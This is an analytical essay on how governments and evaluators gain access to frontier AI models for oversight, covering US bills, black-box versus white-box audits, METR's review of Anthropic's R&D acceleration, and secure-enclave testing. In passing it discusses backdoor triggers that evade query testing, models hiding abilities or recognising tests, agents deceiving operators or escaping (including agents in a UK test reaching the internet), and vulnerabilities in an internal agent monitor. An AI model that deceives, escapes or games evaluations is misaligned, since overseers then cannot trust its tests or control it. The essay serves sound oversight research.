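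Senator Maria Cantwell's proposals of October 2026 would also make testing compulsory, but they are a framework with no legislative text. Roll Call reports that NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. A committee aide suggested that officials with national security expertise could test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would also have to report incidents, including a model unsafely improving itself or other models without human instruction.

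The framework does not specify how it would be enforced. The aide said enforcement could involve civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Cantwell has more often worked on voluntary measures. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored Senator Todd Young's bill, S 3952, which would establish CAISI in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

Republican leaders have other plans. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has said he is working on an AI bill, and Cantwell is not involved in the negotiations. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard that deals with the "patchwork" of state laws. If such a standard replaced the state laws with weaker duties, officials could receive less information than California already does.

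A House bill takes the narrower approach of requiring reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days after discovering a dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would have to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the law covered, and would consult developers and other experts before setting the thresholds for reporting.

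Moran's bill would not let the government check whether a developer had looked for dangerous capabilities. A developer that tested little would have little to report, whereas compulsory testing would not depend on the developer's diligence.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

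## What deeper access reveals that shallow access does not

Some of the bills before Congress would let officials ask for a model's weights and training data, while others would only make developers report incidents. How much an oversight body needs to see depends on what it wants to find out. Questioning a chatbot can show a tester that it gives dangerous advice, but not how its developer trained it or what the company's staff are doing with its unreleased successor.

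### What queries can miss

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that auditors who can only query a model will miss serious faults. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had until then relied mainly on queries, sometimes with a short document describing the model.

One of their reasons is that no tester can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it reads a particular phrase. If the phrase is three words long and the model's vocabulary is 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible phrases. Trying all of them at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years.

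Less exotic failures can also escape a large test. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a tester who runs n random tests and sees no failures can be about 95% confident that

failure rate < 3 / n

A model that passes 10,000 tests in a row might still fail on up to three in every 10,000 questions. If it answers 100 million questions a day, that could mean up to 30,000 failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers do not choose their questions at random.

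Query results can also mislead, because a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, because a language model's stated reasons for an answer often differ from how it produced the answer.

### What internals and records add

With white-box access, a tester can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a harmful answer, instead of searching by trial and error. The tester can also retrain the model to see whether harmful abilities return. Developers try to train these abilities out, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can bring them back. This matters most for a model whose weights might leak or that customers can retrain.

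Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' political views. The auditor can question the model and collect cases in which it treats liberals and conservatives alike, but the next question might produce a different result. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than a set of even-handed answers, though the classifier may have failed because it was too weak.

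Training data and company records can reveal what a developer did, which even complete access to the weights does not show. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found sexual and child-abuse material in them. Records can also reveal that a company relied on an unrepresentative group of people to train a model, or how managers responded to bad results on an internal test.

Casper and colleagues list 14 evaluation techniques and the access each needs. Black-box access allows four of them, and white-box access allows six more. The remaining four require information about how the company built and deployed the system. These counts only cover what auditors could attempt, so an auditor limited to the four black-box techniques might still find the important faults.

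The survey also contains evidence that testers with only black-box access can gain part of the white-box advantage. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them with white-box methods on an open model and then tried them on the closed models. Attacks that people write by hand also work well against language models, but they tend to find different failures because they read like ordinary language, while white-box methods often generate attacks that look like gibberish.

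Since 2024, experience has supported the case for access to safeguard details and company records more clearly than the case for access to weights. The European Commission can now ask for weights but has apparently not done so, while AISI and METR have published results that drew on other kinds of inside information.

### Testing safeguards one layer at a time

Developers usually protect a model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. An ordinary user whose request fails may not be able to tell which layer stopped it.

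Suppose a product has two layers of defense and each independently stops 99% of attacks, so that only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. A tester who made 1,000 attempts on the complete product would probably see no successes and might conclude that it was secure. A tester who could switch off one layer would expect about ten successes against the other and could study what they had in common. The tester would then have to try those attacks on the complete product, because an attack that beats one layer may fail against the other.

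AISI had roughly this kind of access at Anthropic and OpenAI. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by AISI, describes how the institute's specialists in attacking AI systems looked for weaknesses, which the companies then worked to fix. Anthropic, for example, changed its defences in response to what government testers found.

It is hard to say how much of this depended on the special access, because no second team is known to have tried the same task with only an ordinary account. An ordinary customer could have typed either of the tricks that CAISI used to get past Anthropic's safeguards. For weaknesses like these, inside information may mainly help testers find them before an attacker does and explain their cause to the company.

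Outsiders cannot test some safeguards through a company's public products. For example, OpenAI monitors the AI agents that work inside the company with a system that customers never use. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing that system from inside and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed on and before 21 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

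### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's most extensive work inside a company in 2026 examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, includes a threshold for this. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

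In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

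Readers of the public report would have learned that Anthropic was below 2, but not how close it was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then.

METR also did its own assessment, for which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held around 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though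 they would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

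METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. The interviews helped explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

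A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, offers a simple model of the difference. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the computing power grows at its usual rate, then

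speed-up in finding better methods = √(speed-up in research labour)

Cotra estimates that Anthropic would have to find better methods two to three times as fast to double its overall progress. By the formula, that would require AI to speed up the researchers' labour by a factor of four to nine. She thinks the factor needed now may be closer to ten, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

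### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check this model against the best data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions included METR's account of what might slow the research down, intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

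If AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing methods that speed it up would make the danger worse, which is a serious reason to redact them. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had a commercial interest in keeping its methods from competitors. Readers cannot tell which purpose each redaction served.

For an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but it removed nothing. In the later assessment, METR saw much more but could publish a smaller share of what mattered. Deeper access may often have this drawback, because the information a company is most reluctant to publish is also the information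 an outsider cannot get any other way.

METR secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It had less control over what it could examine. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

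### A question about the company

METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models for this assessment. It relied on records and interviews, including the dates when new models became available to most employees. It therefore reached its conclusions through the deepest level of access without using the intermediate levels. A government with only the right to test models could not have reached the same conclusions.

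Tests of released models can provide some evidence of acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use METR's tests of public models this way, but find that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Its internal models' scores make that argument very hard to defend.

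Governments have reason to want this information early. If AI shortens the time between model generations, a public body that waits for each release will have less time to respond and will know less about what is coming. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from AI companies themselves. California requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but a summary can be accurate and still leave out the important detail, as the August report did when it described a figure close to 2 as less than 2.

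METR is a private organisation, and its agreement gave no government a right to the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to seek the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. The European Commission could request the underlying data if it needed them to check Anthropic's compliance with the AI Act. Neither Congress nor the Commission is publicly known to have sought this material.

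Cotra concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Shortly before, the company had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" do so. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. METR's work may therefore not have caused the change.

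### When ordinary queries are enough

Many dangerous abilities show up in ordinary use. If a model can write working attack software, a tester can ask for some and run it in a simulated network. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the same black-box audit methods also work on models with very different internal designs, and that these audits carry less risk than deeper access.

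An earlier review by METR (2026) supports this argument. It examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. With access to non-public material, METR found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, the staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating such a field.

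In that case, inside information exposed a weak argument, but tests and public evidence showed that its conclusion was right. That evidence was enough because the model was far from the danger in question. Once Anthropic's speed-up was close to 2, judging whether it had crossed the threshold required details that only the company had.

Another objection to deep access is that it takes time. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Its later assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of staff time, and a developer is unlikely to delay every release for that long. METR dealt with the short deadline partly by relying on Anthropic, using a questionnaire, an interview and the company's scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran only a few tests of its own.

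Inside information can therefore save time if the evaluator trusts it. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about retraining a model, noting that a developer may have spent months finding settings that work and can share them. Between releases, an evaluator can also study how a company works. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' and the company's understanding of its systems. A team that already knows the company would have less to learn in the two weeks before a launch.

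The hardest problem for both sides is a model that can detect when it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught their models to do well on those tests. Seeing the scores in a company's private files instead of its public report would not resolve that doubt.

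Deeper access only partly helps evaluators judge whether a model's test results can be trusted. Training records can show whether the developer used material resembling the tests, and white-box methods might detect signs that the model has recognised a test. But white-box methods are still unreliable, and an evaluator who trusted them too much could become more confident without being better informed.

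### The least access for each question

For four common questions, the table gives the least access that could support a reasonable answer.

| Question | Least access needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Black-box access to a reduced-safeguard version | The model may hide abilities, or better tools may bring out more |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Black-box access to show that they fail; details of each layer, and a way to test it separately, to argue that they hold | Attackers may invent a method that nobody tried |
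| Was the model trained safely? | Training data and records, with interviews of the staff responsible | Records may be incomplete, or training may have had effects that nobody noticed and that only white-box tests could find |
| How does the company use the model internally? | Usage data, internal test results and staff interviews, even without access to the model | The company's measurements may be poor, or it may withhold some of them |

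## Ways of giving access without losing secrets or model weights

Anthropic let METR read its internal records on terms the two had negotiated. A developer might reasonably refuse such access to a body it trusted less, because trade secrets, personal data and model weights are easy to copy, and nobody can take back a copy once it has spread. This risk is a weaker reason to refuse if testers can do their work without being able to take copies away.

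### What could go wrong

Hurel and colleagues mapped the risks for the think tank RUSI. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with engineers, testers, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Counting separate consultations, 39 experts contributed. The result is a matrix of eight kinds of access against eight risks. A risk is high if that kind of access is a main route to the harm, medium if it helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

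| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Use the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

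After Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Letting people only ask a model questions still carries some risk of theft, because a rival that collects enough answers can train an imitation on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Every other risk gets worse if someone steals a tester's password or the developer forgets to close an account when the test ends.

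Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. The ratings are based on expert judgement and public incidents, most of which did not involve outside testing, so they do not show how often testers cause harm. The matrix also doesn't separate the risk of a type of access from the risk added by giving it to a tester. For example, asking the model questions is rated high for the risk of bypassing safeguards, but every paying customer can ask questions. A tester adds a serious risk mainly when the developer has already weakened the safeguards on the tester's account, because anyone who stole that account would not have to defeat them.

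The study excludes open models and regulators, so it leaves out the risk of a fine, which a company may fear more than theft when a regulator asks for access. It also has no separate category for personal data. Developers, including the study's sponsor Google, have an interest in making access look dangerous, yet Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical testing.

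### Accounts, offices, classified sites and copies

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives the tester an account that skips certain filters or accepts far more questions than usual. The tester's software sends questions and collects the answers, and the developer closes the account when the test is over. NIST (2026) lists a waiver of the terms of service among the provisions of CAISI's agreements, so that CAISI's testers can attack a model's safeguards without breaking the developer's rules.

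When a test needs only questions and answers, the weights can stay on the developer's computers, which largely addresses the concern about theft. Hurel and colleagues suggest further protections, such as physical security keys, passwords that expire automatically and reviews of what the tester asked. The tester has more to worry about than the developer, because it has to trust that the company is running the model it claims to be running and is not keeping the questions. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off its logs, but an outside tester cannot easily confirm that the developer has done so.

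Testers can also work on the developer's premises or machines, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. The company gives them accounts on its own network, lets them read files and run experiments there, and checks anything they want to take out. It must trust a few named people, who will remember some of what they read but would find it very hard to take the weights. The testers must trust that the files are complete and accept that the company can see what they look at. This makes the arrangement unsuitable for an investigator who doesn't want a suspect to know which emails she has opened.

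Testing a model in a classified facility, which CAISI's agreements allow, protects the government's secrets as well as the company's. Only cleared staff can work there, so academics and foreign testers usually can't take part. The developer has to trust the government with its model and may never learn exactly why the model did badly.

Finally, the government can hold its own copy of the model. Its testers can then inspect or retrain it for as long as they like without the developer watching. This is easy with open models, which the government can obtain without the developer's permission. NIST reports that CAISI has evaluated two from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. For a closed model, the developer would have to trust the government's computer security, its staff and its future intentions. The July incident, in which AI agents in a UK government test reached the internet, gives developers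 some reason to hesitate. In October, AISI described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave reduces how much each side must trust the other. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory while it runs, so even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. When an enclave starts, the chip signs a fingerprint of the loaded software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with one they compute from the published source code. This check, called attestation, matters because encryption alone would not stop software inside the enclave from secretly sending the contents to someone.

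Suppose a safety institute wants to know whether an unreleased model gives dangerous help with virology. It has 400 secret questions, and it fears that the developer would train the model on them if it saw them. The developer won't hand over the weights. The two could use the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe:

1. The institute asks for the test. The two sides agree which version of the model to use and what will come out, in this case the number of dangerous answers.
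2. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both sides check the signed fingerprint of the software.
4. The developer supplies a fake model that accepts questions in the same format, so that the institute can write and correct its test program.
5. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The institute uploads its encrypted questions and its program for marking the answers.
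6. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either can black out secret passages, provided the enclave confirms that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the institute the result, say 37 dangerous answers out of 400. It then shuts down and erases what it held.

The agreed result protects the developer because it contains so little. A count from 0 to 400 has 401 possible values, so it carries at most

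log₂(401) ≈ 8.6 bits of information

The weights of even a small language model run to billions of bits, and nobody could rebuild them from the number the institute receives. If the institute also received the model's full answers, it would learn more, but no more than it would by asking the same questions through an ordinary account.

The scheme still requires some trust. It fails if the cloud company that owns the computer colludes with the chip's manufacturer, or if someone finds a flaw in the chip, as researchers have done several times with earlier designs.

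The developer could also submit one model for testing and sell another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the enclave publish a signed record linking the test result to a fingerprint of the weights. Customers could later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint. This would help any oversight body that tests a model early and worries that the developer will change it before release. However, the customers' copy would also have to run in an enclave, which would add to the developer's costs on every sale.

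### What the pilots have tried

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, ran the first pilot with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype around a compressed version of Meta's open Llama 3.1.

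In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind on a company's own secret model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its partners included Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI used unreleased questions from the industry body MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The Singapore institute used its own questions on harmful content in a local context.

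| Pilot | Model | Were the secrets real? | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, UK institute and Anthropic | GPT-2 | No, both sides used public material | 28 minutes to agree and run the test, of which 71 seconds went on transferring data and computing |
| 2025, Cambridge | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | No, the model and tests were public | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip |
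| 2026, AVERI and Singapore's institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size undisclosed | Yes, on both sides | Not published |

The Cambridge prototype was also very slow, producing fewer than two tokens a second compared with 202 on the graphics chip. But most of the extra cost and delay came from using general-purpose processors. On the same kind of processor without an enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $2.61, so the enclave itself roughly doubled the price and reduced the speed by about a tenth. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Trask and colleagues cite a figure from the manufacturer, Nvidia, that these add less than 5% to the computation.

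People cause more of the delay. In 2024, participants spent almost all of the 28 minutes agreeing on what to run, although they were all on the same call and had no real secrets to protect. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Checking an enclave thoroughly takes much longer. When NCC Group (2025) reviewed a comparable Google system for private AI, ten consultants spent 100 person-days and still noted limits to their coverage. An institute with 20 working days before a launch could not start such a review from scratch, but it could do one in advance and reuse the setup for later models.

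The 2026 pilot is the strongest evidence that the method works, but Google owned both the model and the cloud, and the guarantee assumes that the cloud company has no reason to help the other side cheat. Google's own service also verified the signed fingerprint. AVERI accepted that it could not have all of the code that ran Gemini checked, because some of it was proprietary and removing that part would have taken too much engineering. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could not see the questions. That is probably true, but testers had to rely on Google for part of the assurance. The pilot therefore protected Gemini from the testers more convincingly than it protected their questions from Google. Using a different company's cloud would fix part of this.

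Three important uses remain undemonstrated.

- **Large models.** Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip. The biggest models need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could give away how a model is built.
- **Inspection of a model's internals.** None of the three pilots tried it, although this is where an enclave would add most. For plain questions, an ordinary account already keeps the weights safe.
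- **Agents.** Testing an agent may require a simulated network and tools, and testers often change their approach as they watch what it does. A program that both sides have approved in advance leaves little room for that.

The hardware is more developed than the tests that use it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a consumer AI service that uses similar sealed chips on Google's cloud. Apple considers the service capable of running at global scale. Apple's problem is easier, because it mainly has to hide the user's data and can let outsiders inspect its software. In a model test, both sides have secrets, which sometimes include their code.

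CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), but the agreement doesn't commit any developer to using the results. Philanthropy has paid for much of the development. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10.9 million over two years, an annual amount equal to more than half of CAISI's yearly budget.

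The same method can protect personal data. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a platform that tests medical AI on patients' records without exposing the records or the model's code. An auditor could use a similar platform to check a benefits algorithm for bias, receiving only the error rate for each group. The auditor would have to leave out very small groups, because a rate calculated from two claimants could reveal something about each of them. Many public auditors do not need this protection, because the law already lets them read personal records in confidence.

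### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Other inspectors routinely see valuable secrets without special hardware. Bank examiners in the United States read loan files, internal risk models and the minutes of board meetings. An examiner who reveals borrowers' names without permission can go to prison. A bank that gives its supervisor a privileged legal document keeps the right to withhold it from everyone else, including people suing the bank.

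These rules would transfer well to the records of AI companies. Documents and interviews have to be protected by duties of confidentiality and penalties for breaking them, because an enclave can't hide an email from the person who has to read it. The comparison is weaker for model weights. A stolen loan file harms one bank and its customers, while anyone with enough computing power can use stolen weights, and the thief may be beyond the reach of the law. Banks also can't turn examiners away because they need a licence to operate, which frontier developers don't.

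Nuclear safeguards are a closer parallel for technology that could be dangerous if it spread. Under the Additional Protocol, which many states have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state can cover equipment or restrict an inspector's route to protect sensitive designs, but it must still let inspectors reach a credible conclusion. An enclave similarly lets the tester answer a question without seeing all the relevant information.

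But nuclear inspectors mainly track material. If a few kilograms of uranium leave a plant, a careful count can reveal the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so AI testers have to prevent copying because they might never detect it.

### Which refusals would remain

A developer can already let outsiders test a model by question and answer while keeping the weights on its own servers. This removes a common reason for refusing such tests, the fear that the weights will be stolen. That fear remains a fair objection to tests of a model's internals until someone shows that an enclave can handle a large model.

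Misuse is harder to rule out, because a tester who can ask a model anything can use it to find ways into real networks without access to the weights. An enclave that releases only a score would prevent this, but it would also keep testers from exploring freely and discovering problems nobody thought to ask about. A developer and an oversight body could reasonably disagree about how much of that freedom testers should give up.

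New York City could already have shown its task force members sensitive systems in closed meetings, so no technology would have removed its privacy and security objections to giving them examples.

A sealed test with an agreed result might have met part of the White House's security concern about letting British testers see new models early. It would not have addressed the other reason an official gave, that the companies were American. NIST says CAISI's tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An official who saw foreign testing as a step towards such regulation would object even if nothing could leak.

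Giving access can expose a company to legal risk even when there is no risk of theft. A test might reveal a danger, and if the company released the model anyway, the result could help a regulator or someone suing for damages. Secure hardware increases this risk because a signed result is harder to dispute. A rule like the one for banks, which lets them share a document with their overseer without giving it to every litigant, would reduce the risk. The rule would also make it harder for injured people to obtain evidence, so a legislature might want to limit it to documents that are already privileged.

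An oversight body can sometimes learn why a developer is really refusing access by offering a safer arrangement. If the developer says it fears theft but turns down a test that keeps the weights on its own servers, it probably has another objection. Refusing an enclave today would not support the same conclusion, because the developer could honestly doubt a method that nobody has publicly tried on a model as large as its own.

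## Staff, skill and authority to act once information arrives

When the European Commission gained the power to demand access to AI models in August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced ones had 36 people. Some critics think staff shortages like this limit oversight more than missing information does. Europe is a good place to test this argument because its law has already removed part of the access problem. An oversight body also needs staff who can understand what they receive, enough independence to report what they find, and some way to make a developer respond.

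### Staff and budgets

The figure of 36 comes from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, published by Agence Europe. She said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. In May, five members of the Parliament had warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

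The Commission's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them in August, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement of the AI Act, and nobody has enough experience of this work to know how many people it takes.

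Outside experts fill some of the gap. The Commission has an advisory panel of 60 scientists and also wants to use specialised AI safety firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*. But the AI Office's own staff still have to decide which model to examine and defend that decision in court. Senior posts have also been hard to fill. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and it was still vacant when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* the following year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser.

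Britain's AISI is larger. DSIT (2026), the government department then responsible for it, reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A government reorganisation may slow the institute down. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned in July that such changes take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI".

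CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The administration has given CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Governments have to work around a shortage of skilled staff. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists a top salary of £145,000. Base pay is £74,605, and the institute nearly doubles it with a technical allowance to attract senior specialists. The Star reports that some of the institute's staff still gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Such workarounds are a sign that skill is scarce, just as buying a commercial subscription to a model is a sign that access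 is limited.

### How long a thorough evaluation takes

Testers can show that a safeguard can fail much faster than they can support a claim that a model is safe, because one success is enough to prove the flaw. In the spring of 2026, AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

The cost of testing is rising as models improve. In July, AISI warned that the cyber risk a test reveals depends on how much computing power the testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed if given three days.

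Long tests also use up the time before release. Suppose each attempt takes three days and testers need to study one attempt before designing the next. They could finish two attempts in a week, which is roughly how long outside evaluators had for two Claude models in 2025, and about nine in the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Running many copies of a test at once saves time only if the testers already know what to look for.

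More staff would help with a different problem, which is that developers often release models close together. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released one model and OpenAI released two. If a thorough evaluation of one model for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation took ten people four weeks, a unit of 36 could test all three at the same time and have six people left to read companies' replies, write guidance and prepare cases. Ten is an invented number, and the AI Act does not require the Commission to test every model before launch, so a small unit could choose one model and examine it well.

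CAISI also has a small budget. If it did 20 evaluations a year and spent its entire budget on them, it would have $500,000 for each, including salaries. A developer can make up for testers' small budgets by letting them use its model for free, as Anthropic did for METR, but the testers then depend on the company for computing power as well as for the model.

### Independence from the government

In the United States, inspectors general have strong legal rights to information but little protection against a president who wants to dismiss them. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities". Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each dismissal that a 2022 law requires.

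Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate the officials, reasoning that the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement therefore gave them very little protection.

After the dismissals, each office kept its legal power to obtain records, and an acting head could still demand them. But someone who could lose the job at once might hesitate to press a department for records its leaders wanted to hide. In February 2025 the White House dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development, the day after he published a report criticising the effects of the administration's cuts to the agency. It gave no reason. The timing is evidence that publishing a critical report can be risky, though it is conjecture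 whether other inspectors general now ask for fewer records.

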